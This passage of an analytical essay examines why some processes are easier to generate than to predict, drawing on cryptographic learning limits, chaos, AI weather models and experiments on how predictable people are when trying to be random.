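Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved the classic result in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). Their learner sees random examples that an unknown rule has labelled "yes" or "no", and has to predict the labels of new ones. The proof relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Suppose each example is an encrypted bit and its label is the original bit. Someone without the key can make any number of labelled examples by choosing bits and encrypting them.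 A fast learner that could use these to label new examples even slightly better than chance would break the encryption.

With the key built in and the input written in a suitable way, the decryption rule fits in a short logical formula or a small finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. So no fast algorithm can learn every short formula or every small automaton, whatever form its model takes. This assumes that certain number problems are hard, such as factoring products of two large primes.

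It also assumes that the learner cannot choose its examples. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can identify any finite automaton quickly if it can test strings of its own choosing and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. At least for automata, then, being able to experiment can remove the computational obstacle.

A second standard problem, parity with noise, shows the difference between lacking data and lacking computation. The learner must find a secret set of positions in a 300-bit string. It sees random strings, each labelled with whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If all the labels are correct, each example gives a linear equation, and a little over 300 examples are usually enough to find the set by Gaussian elimination.

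Now suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. A thousand examples still contain enough information to identify the true set, which will agree with about 900 of the labels, while almost certainly no other set will agree with more than 850. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets to check, and elimination no longer works because combining equations spreads the errors. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method than checking every set, but its running time still grows roughly as 2 to the power n/log n. Cryptographers conjecture that no fast method exists, though this doesn't follow from the hardness of factoring.

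Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch connected this problem to hidden Markov models in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models* (2005). They gave a fast learning algorithm for models that meet a technical condition, roughly that different hidden states have sufficiently different effects on the output. They noted that without such a condition, learning hidden Markov models is at least as hard as learning parity with noise.

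For example, a small machine could repeatedly emit 300 random bits followed by one bit that gives the parity of the bits at the secret positions, with a 10% chance of error. The machine only has to remember where it is in the block and whether the number of 1s so far at those positions is odd or even, which takes about 600 states, or less than 10 bits of memory. An observer who knows the secret positions can keep the same count from the visible bits, so in this case prediction needs no more memory than generation. But an observer who doesn't know the positions must first find them by solving parity with noise.

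This failure makes the observer's predictions only slightly worse on average, though. No observer can predict the first 300 bits of each block better than chance, and only the last bit is at all predictable. An observer who never learns the rule does 0.53 bits worse per 301-bit block than one who knows it.

Each of these results shows that no fast method can learn every rule in some class, but a typical rule in that class may still be easy to learn. The 40 hidden Markov models that Balcells and colleagues gave to language models were learnable from a few thousand symbols, even though learning hidden Markov models in general is probably intractable.

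### Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

Yudkowsky's list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, shows how one-way functions can appear in ordinary text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) he adds a second example, a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters that looks random. The writer of the list chooses a text, computes its hash, and puts the hash first. To predict the text, a reader has to find an input that produces this hash, and for a good hash function no known method is much faster than trying inputs one by one.

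How hard this is depends on what the writer chose. If the text is one English word, a computer can hash the whole dictionary in less than a second and find the match. If it is 20 random letters and digits, there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need about 20 million billion years to try them all.

The order of the items on each line also affects how hard they are to predict. If each text came before its hash, a predictor that knew the hash function could quickly compute the hash. Similarly, if the two primes came before their product, it could multiply them. Reversing the order doesn't change the entropy of the list, because each line contains the same information, but it does change which part the predictor has to work out from the other.

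Yudkowsky uses these examples to argue that the skill needed to predict text can exceed that of the people who wrote it. He also mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, whose next words may depend on events that no human could have foreseen. With enough computation, a predictor could work out the text from its hash, but the first half of a news story may not contain the information needed to predict the second half.

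### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has made a broader claim, which applies even to an observer who knows both the rule and the state. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argues that a useful predictor has to work out what a system will do faster than the system does it, but that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any predictor's. If so, in general the only way to find out what such a system will do is to go through all the steps. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

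His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each new row from the one above. Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it was black. From a random first row, it produces a pattern that looks random indefinitely, but it has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the first row was black, so the observer can skip the rows in between. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 110, which can carry out any computation given the right first row.

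In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction is held to the strictest possible standards. He points out that Wolfram gave no formal proof and did not define "as many steps of computation" precisely, and he considers several ways to make the idea exact.

On one reading, irreducibility follows from the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no single algorithm can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Different algorithms can still give correct answers for large groups of cases. Another reading is based on how running times grow. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of a population of bacteria that doubles each generation. Over n generations, adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, doubling the total takes n, and calculating 2ⁿ directly takes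 about log n. A process is irreducible in this sense if no method has a better growth rate. But two methods with the same growth rate can differ greatly in speed over any finite period, so the faster one can still predict the slower one's result.

A third reading equates irreducibility with NP-hardness, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that only exact solutions to such problems are out of reach, and that fast approximate ones are often good enough. He also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells of irreducible automata into larger blocks. The coarser patterns sometimes followed a simpler rule that was easy to predict. He argues that real forecasts are always approximate and limited in time, and that scoring rules grade them on a scale. Showing that perfect prediction is impossible therefore doesn't show that a process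 is unpredictable in any sense that matters to science.

This is a good reply to Wolfram. Faster hardware also gets around irreducibility, because a computer that knows the rule and the current state can run through the same steps sooner than the system itself. Neither reply works against a pseudorandom generator. Its definition rules out approximate prediction, since no feasible predictor can do noticeably better than chance on even one bit, and an observer who doesn't know the generator's state can't run ahead of it. The observer can still predict whatever would be predictable about real coin flips. For example, they can be more than 99% sure that the next thousand bits will contain between 450 and 550 ones.

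### Why powerful predictors are complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018) proves a limit that holds even with unlimited data, memory and computing time. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it always gets the next symbol right.

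No predictor can learn every sequence that a program can produce, because a program can run a copy of the predictor and always output the opposite of its forecast. For example, a predictor might predict 0 at first and then always predict that the last symbol will repeat. The program outputs 1, the predictor predicts another 1, the program outputs 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence that this predictor gets wrong every time.

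Such a program needs only a few instructions besides its copy of the predictor, so the defeating sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, its defeating sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than this can learn all of these sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits and predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far.

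The theorem concerns predictors that must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated its beginning. But for each n, there are individual sequences of complexity close to n that only predictors of about the same complexity can learn.

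Pseudorandom sequences are predictable in the setting of Legg's main theorem, which allows unlimited computing time. A seed and a rule make a short program, so his predictor can find it by trying all short programs, though this would take far too long in practice. He notes that similar bounds hold when computing time is limited.

The theorem implies that a superintelligence would need a long program to predict people, which is no great obstacle for a system that fills a data centre. The defeating sequence is also a poor model of a person, because someone could produce it only by knowing the superintelligence's forecasts and doing the opposite. They would have to find out what it had forecast, or it would have to be simple enough for them to work out its forecasts in their head.

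### How far complexity limits practical power

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI will never greatly surpass humans. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument from articles by Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. The argument is that most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, and gains only slightly from doing so. Gwern thinks nearly every step is questionable or false. Myhrvold's own examples include chess and Go, which are very hard problems in theory, yet computers already play both far better than people.

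Complexity theorems usually concern how hard it is to find exact answers in the worst case. Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to find the shortest tour of 100 cities. That figure makes sense only if the demon checks practically every route. Gwern notes that people have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

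The theorems also leave out constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ enormously in speed. Szeider's calculation gives an extreme example of the reverse, an algorithm whose better growth rate would never make it faster on a real computer. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect methods than ours.

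Pseudorandom generators are the main exception to Gwern's argument, because cryptographers define them so that most of these workarounds fail. The table compares them with planning a tour.

| Way around a hard problem | Planning a tour | Predicting pseudorandom bits |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an approximate answer | Often almost as good as the best | Any noticeable edge over chance would break the generator |
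| Rely on typical cases being easier | Works for many real maps | Fails, because typical seeds are hard |
| Let the algorithm make random choices | Often speeds up the search | The definition already allows for this |
| Use a million times more computing power | Makes larger maps feasible | Lets a brute-force search cover seeds 20 bits longer |
| Change the problem | Move a depot or drop a stop | Steal the seed |

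Extra computing power helps with some problems much more than others. If the time to solve a problem grows as n³, a million times more power allows cases 100 times larger. But each extra bit in a pseudorandom generator's seed doubles the work of trying every seed, so the same increase in power covers only about 20 more bits. Modern generators commonly use 256-bit seeds.

The approach in the last row is often the easiest. Gwern lists methods that the National Security Agency used, according to leaked documents, such as planting hardware in computers on their way to customers and stealing keys. He concludes that the existence of one-way functions is often one of the least important factors in whether a system is secure. He also quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, a forecaster who can't work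 out which of five roads a driver will take can make the choice predictable by closing four of them.

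## Noise, chaos and the return on better prediction

Unlimited computing power would make a pseudorandom generator predictable, but it would not help predict a fair coin's next flip, because earlier flips contain no information about it.

### Irreducible uncertainty

The irreducible uncertainty about an outcome is its conditional entropy given everything the predictor has seen. In the two-coin game from the first section, someone who knows the rules but has heard no calls has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the next flip. A listener who has heard every earlier call and reasons perfectly has 0.72 bits on average. More thought cannot lower that figure, but looking behind the screen before each flip would lower it to 0.5 bits, all from tosses of the fair coin.

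### Chaos

A chaotic process can follow a rule with no randomness and still be unpredictable, because small errors in measuring its state grow exponentially. One such process doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, and then 0.6 again. If the true starting number was 0.301, the error of 0.001 doubles at every step. After eight steps, the forecast is 0.8 and the true number is 0.056.

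If the starting error is only 0.000001, it takes 18 steps to grow as large. In general, a forecast that is useful until its error reaches Δ, and that starts with an error of ε, lasts for

n = log₂(Δ/ε)

steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log₂ 1,000 steps, or about ten. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another ten. More computing power adds none, since the arithmetic was never the difficulty.

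*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its forecast position, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles that difference, so the true path and the forecast path spread apart on the way to the next bumper. With these dimensions, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce, so an error the width of an atom reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss a bumper entirely.

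Measuring the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre would be enough to predict about six bounces. Measuring it to the width of an atom, which is ten thousand times more precise, would only double that. Even greater precision wouldn't help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that this limit applies to any intelligence, however good its simulation.

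In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that approximate data about a chaotic system may not allow even an approximate forecast, even if exact data would allow an exact one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the exact case in 1814, describing an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore see the whole future. In a chaotic system, better measurement extends a forecast only logarithmically, and thermal and quantum effects eventually stop measurement from improving. Tasks that depend on forecasting such a system therefore have a low ceiling on skill, even for unlimited intelligence.

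The long-run statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact path is not. In the doubling game, nobody with a rough measurement can say where the number will be after 100 steps, but for almost any starting number it will spend about a tenth of its time between 0.3 and 0.4. In other chaotic systems, the statistics may also drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts.

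Even perfect measurement would not make every simple system predictable. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine, devised by the physicist Cristopher Moore, in which the ball's path carries out a computation and the ball leaves the box when the computation ends. Predicting whether the ball will ever leave is then the halting problem, which no single method can solve for every starting position. But the machine would have to encode its data in ever finer digits of the ball's position, and a real ball's position isn't defined that precisely.

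### What AI weather models have changed

Weather is the standard example of chaos, and Heninger and Johnson write that simulations of it become useless after about ten days. In theory, the limit is even stricter than the doubling game suggests, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the larger features. Each improvement in the starting data therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added a day, and each later halving added half as much time as the previous one, no amount of precision could add more than two days. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

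Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that reducing today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days. They suspect the true limit is later. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the recorded starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

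These starting conditions were found in hindsight, and nobody knows how to find them in advance. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, but reduced the error of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. The experiment is a reason to doubt the two-week limit, but it doesn't disprove it.

AI weather models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, although an earlier estimate had put the requirement at around 10³⁰ years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based simulations, but much more slowly in AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four leading AI models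 that forecast probabilities also struggle to reproduce this rapid early growth.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to the training data, which leave out small, fast-changing features. The models learn how these features affect the large-scale weather on average, so they don't have to track each one, and errors in tracking them don't carry over into the forecast. The researchers tested this with a simple artificial system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one given everything. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves an hour at a time. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the hourly version also has to take 24 times as many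 steps.

So a forecaster may do better by ignoring detail it can't follow. This means we can't infer much about how well a coarser model can do from a limit on predicting the details of a process, which weakens any argument that people are unpredictable just because there is chaos in the brain.

### How close humans are to the limit

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes a similar point to Heninger and Johnson's about forecasting horizons. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements, so even a superhuman intelligence may have only a limited advantage. But he adds that just because a limit exists doesn't mean humans are anywhere near it.

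His evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. In the doubling game, tripling the horizon from 10 steps to 30 would require measuring to one part in a billion instead of one part in a thousand. The superforecasters had no such advantage in data, and Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. So the other participants must have been much less accurate than their information allowed, at least over these periods. For events three to five years away, accuracy falls towards chance.

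*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much. If planning requires prediction, and chaos is common, then humans shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they do. The paper says the real question is whether humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. This would be very difficult to show, especially because most people expect human knowledge to keep growing.

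### Steering instead of forecasting

Professional pinball players do far better than a 12-bounce limit would suggest. As Heninger acknowledges, they catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that score points and return it, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. He still sees a limit here, because players improve by avoiding the chaos rather than mastering it. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that this concedes the argument, since the players' scores have almost no upper limit. Another commenter quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

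In the doubling game, someone can control the number even when they can't forecast it far ahead. If they can measure it to within 0.001, they can forecast it for about eight steps. But if they can also measure and nudge it at every step, they can keep bringing it back to within 0.001 of the path they want, and each doubling will leave it at most 0.002 away. They can do this forever without measuring more precisely. If they can act only at every tenth step, the error grows about a thousandfold in between, and they lose control.

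AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) states the condition more generally. The corrections must come faster than the system's Lyapunov time, which is roughly how long errors take to grow by a fixed factor. They must also be able to cancel the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. This is hard if those disturbances are atomic events deep inside the system.

The comment on pinball adds that speed, accurate prediction and forceful intervention can partly replace one another. Fusion reactors, for example, confine a chaotic plasma using control systems that are fast but not very clever. Chaos can help the controller, because a small push in the right place has a large effect later. In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader calls chaotic systems "steerable" for this reason. Another replies that steering works only with ongoing intervention, and that other agents in the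 system can resist it.

The reply therefore refutes any general claim that an agent can achieve only what it can forecast. It is weaker when the agent has only one chance to act or cannot see the results in time. Whether anyone could steer a person this way depends on how often they could observe and influence that person.

### Predictive efficiency

Even where better prediction is possible, it may not be worth much. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult. It argues that each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but it doubts their conclusion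 that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

Gietelink Oldenziel has proposed a measure of this kind of return, which he calls predictive efficiency. It is the ratio E/C, where E is the predictable information and C is the entropy of the causal states, so it measures bits of useful forecast per bit of memory. It is 1 for a traffic light that changes in a fixed order, 0.53 for the coin that repeats 90% of the time, and 0.007 for the coin that repeats 55% of the time.

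He suggests that archaeology and long-term political forecasting have low predictive efficiency, because getting a single correct bit about the distant past or future can take enormous expertise. In such fields, greater intelligence would bring only modest gains, even if there is a lot left to learn.

His example of low efficiency starts with 100 flips of a fair coin, of which k land heads. A final flip then lands heads with probability k/100. Only the number of heads matters, so there are 101 causal states, one for each value of k from 0 to 100. Their entropy is

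C ≈ ½ log₂(2πe × 25) ≈ 4.4 bits.

Gietelink Oldenziel gives E as about 0.02 bits, but this is too high. When a coin's chance of heads p is close to one half, its entropy falls short of 1 bit by about (2/ln 2)(p − ½)². Here p has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the average of (p − ½)² is 0.0025. This gives

E ≈ 2.885 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.007 bits.

The efficiency is therefore about 0.0017, not the 0.0046 he reports.

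A commenter objected that intelligence does very well on this task, because an intelligent forecaster can say 50% and be nearly optimal. The corrected figure strengthens the objection, because someone who always says 50% loses only 0.007 bits compared with a perfect forecaster. Even someone who counts all 100 flips and bets on the more common side will win only 54% of the time. There is little to gain on this task, so an intelligent agent could spend its effort elsewhere. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that low efficiency is an observation about a field, not a criticism of it.

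The ratio has other weaknesses as a measure of what intelligence is worth. It counts the memory needed for a perfect forecast, but a predictor that remembers only which side came up more often needs about 1 bit and captures nearly two thirds of the predictable information. The ratio also ignores computation. For the squaring generator in the previous section, the past output determines the future output and E equals C, so the efficiency is 1 even when no feasible computation can make the forecast.

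The ratio also doesn't measure what a forecast is worth. John Kelly showed in 1956 that a gambler offered fair odds, with E bits of information per bet, can multiply their money by 2ᴱ per bet in the long run. With 0.007 bits, the money doubles about every 140 bets. So an edge that is worth little in one decision can be worth a lot to someone who can use it thousands of times.

### Which improvements help with which limits

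In the table, "more intelligence" means better reasoning from the same data on the same hardware.

| Limit | More intelligence | More computation | More data | Better sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True noise | No help | No help | No help beyond learning the odds | No help |
| Chaos | Can find coarser patterns that stay predictable | Little help once the model runs accurately | Helps to learn the rule | Add a few steps for each large gain in precision |
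| Limited memory | Can find good approximations that need less memory | Helps if it includes more memory | No help | Help if they reveal the hidden state |
| Hard computation | Helps if a shortcut exists | Helps with many problems, but barely with pseudorandom bits | Little help once the answer is determined | Help if they reveal the hidden state, such as a seed |
| Too little data | Makes better use of what there is | Helps only if the existing data are not yet fully used | Helps directly | Help if each observation reveals more |

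## Whether human behaviour is of the hard-to-predict kind

Many ciphers and some small hidden Markov models are much easier to run than to predict. Premise 2 is that the same is true of people, and premise 4 is that the difficulty arises at the level of detail that matters. Both premises need evidence about people.

The human brain is a large generator, with around 86 billion neurons, and no computer could store an exact belief state covering everything they might be doing. This makes premise 2 almost trivially true of exact prediction. But most of that activity may have little effect on whether someone orders tea or coffee, and an approximate forecast can require far fewer computing resources than an exact one. The premise matters only if good approximate forecasts also require a lot of computing resources.

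Researchers could test this by giving a predictor a fixed record of someone's behaviour and increasing amounts of memory and computing time. If its forecasts kept improving, memory or computation must have been limiting them. If they stopped improving, the remaining uncertainty would probably come from noise or a shortage of data, but it could also come from something like a pseudorandom generator in the brain, whose output would look just like noise. Researchers would have to look inside the brain to find out which.

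How predictable a person is also depends on what the predictor is trying to forecast. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters of an English text has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next letter. At 1 bit per letter, a 100-letter sentence carries 100 bits of uncertainty, so even the best forecaster would give a typical sentence of that length a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Knowing the writer would help, but it would have to remove nearly all of the 100 bits to make the exact sentence predictable.

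By contrast, a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit of information, and a broad trait, such as being careful with money, may barely change from year to year.

### Predicting what people write

The best-known dispute about predicting exact words is in the replies to Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. His lists of primes and hashes show that predicting text can take more skill than writing it, but he also claims that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being a human.

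In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone told to make up random words says, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability of coming next. To do so, it has to work out what would occur to the speaker, who only had to say whatever came to mind.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replies that part of what brains do is also prediction, of the signals from the senses, and that doing this without limits on resources would be roughly as hard as predicting all text. He thinks brains and language models differ in what they observe, how they are built and how they use limited resources, but not in how hard their task is.

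Kulveit divides human errors into systematic ones, which a predictor can often reproduce by imitating the process behind them, and random ones, which he compares to lottery numbers. He thinks that giving the made-up word "mongo" a 20% chance would take far more data and computation than even a superintelligence would have. A predictor with limited resources would not devote much of them to predicting a list of such words.

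Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects that calling one task "harder" than another means little without specifying how well each must be done. A text predictor can keep improving almost indefinitely, and so can an animal at passing on its genes. He thinks predicting text as well as GPT-4 does is probably much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it. He compares this to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of the time by playing at random.

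Christiano also asks how a model gets its ability. It may reason in its own way to predict what a person will say, or it may copy the steps of human reasoning and reach the answer as a person would. A model that copies these steps has a shortcut that a codebreaker doesn't, because it can reuse much of the process it is trying to predict.

Yudkowsky is right that human text doesn't limit how skilled its predictor can be, but this doesn't tell us how much of the difficulty of predicting it comes from the people who wrote it. The primes and hashes are hard to predict because of number theory and cryptography, and a short program could have produced them. The "mongo" example is about a person, but Yudkowsky and Kulveit are both guessing about it. If the speaker was equally likely to pick any of 10,000 made-up words, a predictor would need about 11 bits of information to give the right one a 20%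 probability. Nobody has measured whether the speaker's posts and first three words contain that much information about the word.

Kulveit wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 covers the writing of all humanity, which no single human mind could do. But he expected that a human who studied one customer in depth would recommend products to that customer better than Amazon's system does. At the time, researchers had not yet tested digital twins on a large scale.

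### People who try to be unpredictable

A person's next choice is easier to study than their exact words, because researchers can check thousands of guesses. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) describes a basic consensus that people follow systematic patterns, which make their decisions predictable. Much of the evidence comes from people trying to be random.

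A common test is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random with equal probability will win about half the rounds in the long run, whatever the opponent does. A machine can therefore win more than half in the long run only if the human follows some pattern.

Engineers at Bell Labs built machines to play this game in the 1950s. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that David Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds. That is only 53%, but luck alone would produce at least that many wins less than once in a billion attempts.

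Shannon built a smaller machine. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. If the player had responded in the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that response again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Its whole record of the player fitted into 16 bits. When the two men connected their machines to each other, Shannon's won about 55% of the rounds.

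Tian and colleagues wrote a program based on the assumption that players try to think ahead. A player might expect the opponent to repeat their last choice, or expect the opponent to expect that, and so on. With only two options, any number of these steps leads to one of four rules: copy the opponent's last choice, do the opposite of it, repeat one's own last choice, or switch. The program estimates which rules the player is using and how those rules change after a win or a loss.

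The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers over 150 rounds each. When it chose at random instead, neither side gained a clear lead. A program needs to guess right only about 55 or 56% of the time to win nine such matches in ten, so the 27 wins do not require a deep understanding of the players.

The results for rock-paper-scissors are similar. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combines several simple models, which use different numbers of past moves, and follows whichever has done best over the last few rounds. The program played 300 rounds against each of 52 students, who earned money for winning, and beat more than 95% of them. On average, it won about 37 more rounds than it lost. Guessing the next move correctly 42% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, would give about that margin.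 Some students were far more predictable, and against one of them the program won 198 rounds and lost 47.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) measured predictability without a game. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, they asked people to type strings of eight imaginary coin flips and told them they would be paid only if an algorithm could not confidently identify the strings as human. After removing people who often repeated the same string, they had 21,975 strings from 471 people. They forecast the eighth flip from the first seven, using how often heads had followed the same seven flips in other strings.

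Always saying 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25 on this task, and these forecasts lowered it only to 0.2441. With half the data the error was 0.2458, which suggests that unlimited data would lower it to about 0.2424. Even then, a forecaster would guess the eighth flip correctly at most 59% of the time. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that people's imaginary coin flips were still less predictable than those of most language models of the period.

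The largest collection of human choices of this kind comes from physics. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, recruited about 100,000 people to type unpredictable zeros and ones, which were used to choose the measurements in quantum physics experiments. An online game scored the participants on how well they evaded prediction by a learning algorithm. They typed 97 million digits. About 64% of neighbouring digits differed, so always guessing a switch would have been right that often. Yet knowing this lowers the uncertainty about the next digit only from 1 bit to 0.94 bits.

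These forecasts treat everyone alike, but data about the individual can make them more accurate. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, had 20 students produce two series of 300 random digits from 1 to 9, at one per second, then used the patterns in one series to predict the other. On average, 27% of the predictions were correct, compared with 11% by chance. For the most predictable student, 46% were correct. Predictions based on someone else's series were less accurate.

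The patterns in people's attempts at random sequences also differ from person to person. Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, asked 115 people for random digits and measured how similar any two series were. Two series from the same person were more similar than two from different people 96.5% of the time. The measure worked about as well for 20 participants who came back a week later. The researchers found no sign that the patterns came from birth dates, telephone numbers or postcodes.

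So simple programs can beat chance against people who are trying to be random, which means that an unaided person is not a pseudorandom generator in the cryptographic sense. But most of the uncertainty remains, even with more elaborate predictors. Wang and colleagues' program did about as well with five component models as with ten, though the two versions played different people. Fudenberg and colleagues' table of frequencies slightly outperformed a more complex machine-learning method on the same flips.

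This looks more like the result of noise or missing information than of too little memory or computation. The evidence is weak, though, because all these predictors were small by today's standards. Fudenberg and colleagues also suggest that additional data, such as typing speed, might improve the forecasts.

Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, try to explain why people are too erratic in many ordinary tasks but too regular when they try to be random. They propose that in both cases the mind produces each item by taking a small step from the one before. In one of their experiments, people asked to produce a random series of human heights changed direction, from rising to falling or back, at 47% of steps, compared with 65% when the same heights were shuffled. The best-fitting model tends to keep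 moving in the same direction for a while.

If this is right, the last few items show roughly where the person is and which way they are heading. This reveals most of the hidden state, so the gap between generating and predicting should be small, at least for this task.

People may become harder to predict when they play against other people. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026), nine people played 108 matches of rock-paper-scissors against one another. The researchers measured how far each player's 300 moves could be compressed, since sequences with repeated patterns compress further. Most sequences fell within the range that people had produced against a computer playing at random, but a few were less compressible than any of those. The result is tentative because the study had only nine players.

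There is little reason to avoid a pattern that nobody exploits. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites a study of macaques that played against a computer that moved at random. The macaques ended up making the same move more than 90% of the time. Most people are not trying to hide what they will do next in daily life, so experiments in which people try to be random probably understate how predictable their ordinary choices are.

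### Deciding by coin or cipher

People can make themselves less predictable by using a random device. Kim and colleagues note that people have long used dice, coins and cards for gambling, divination and decisions, perhaps because they sensed that their own choices were not random enough. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants, a predictor that can't observe the toss has one bit of uncertainty about where they will eat. More intelligence won't reduce that uncertainty, because it comes from noise.

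A person can choose to make premise 2 true of themselves by basing their choices on a cipher's output, which would make them unpredictable for computational reasons instead. Suppose their phone runs a pseudorandom generator from a secret key, and they go to the Italian restaurant whenever it outputs a 1. If the generator is secure, nobody without the key can do better than guess where they will eat. A person could even do something like this by hand with Solitaire, a cipher designed by Bruce Schneier. Its hidden state is the order of a deck of 54 cards, which holds about 237 bits, although others later found a slight bias in its output.

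It would be true only of the decisions they hand over, though. A predictor could still know which two restaurants were on the list and when the person usually eats, and a predictor that could read the phone would have the key. Randomising also leads to worse choices on average, unless the options are about equally good.

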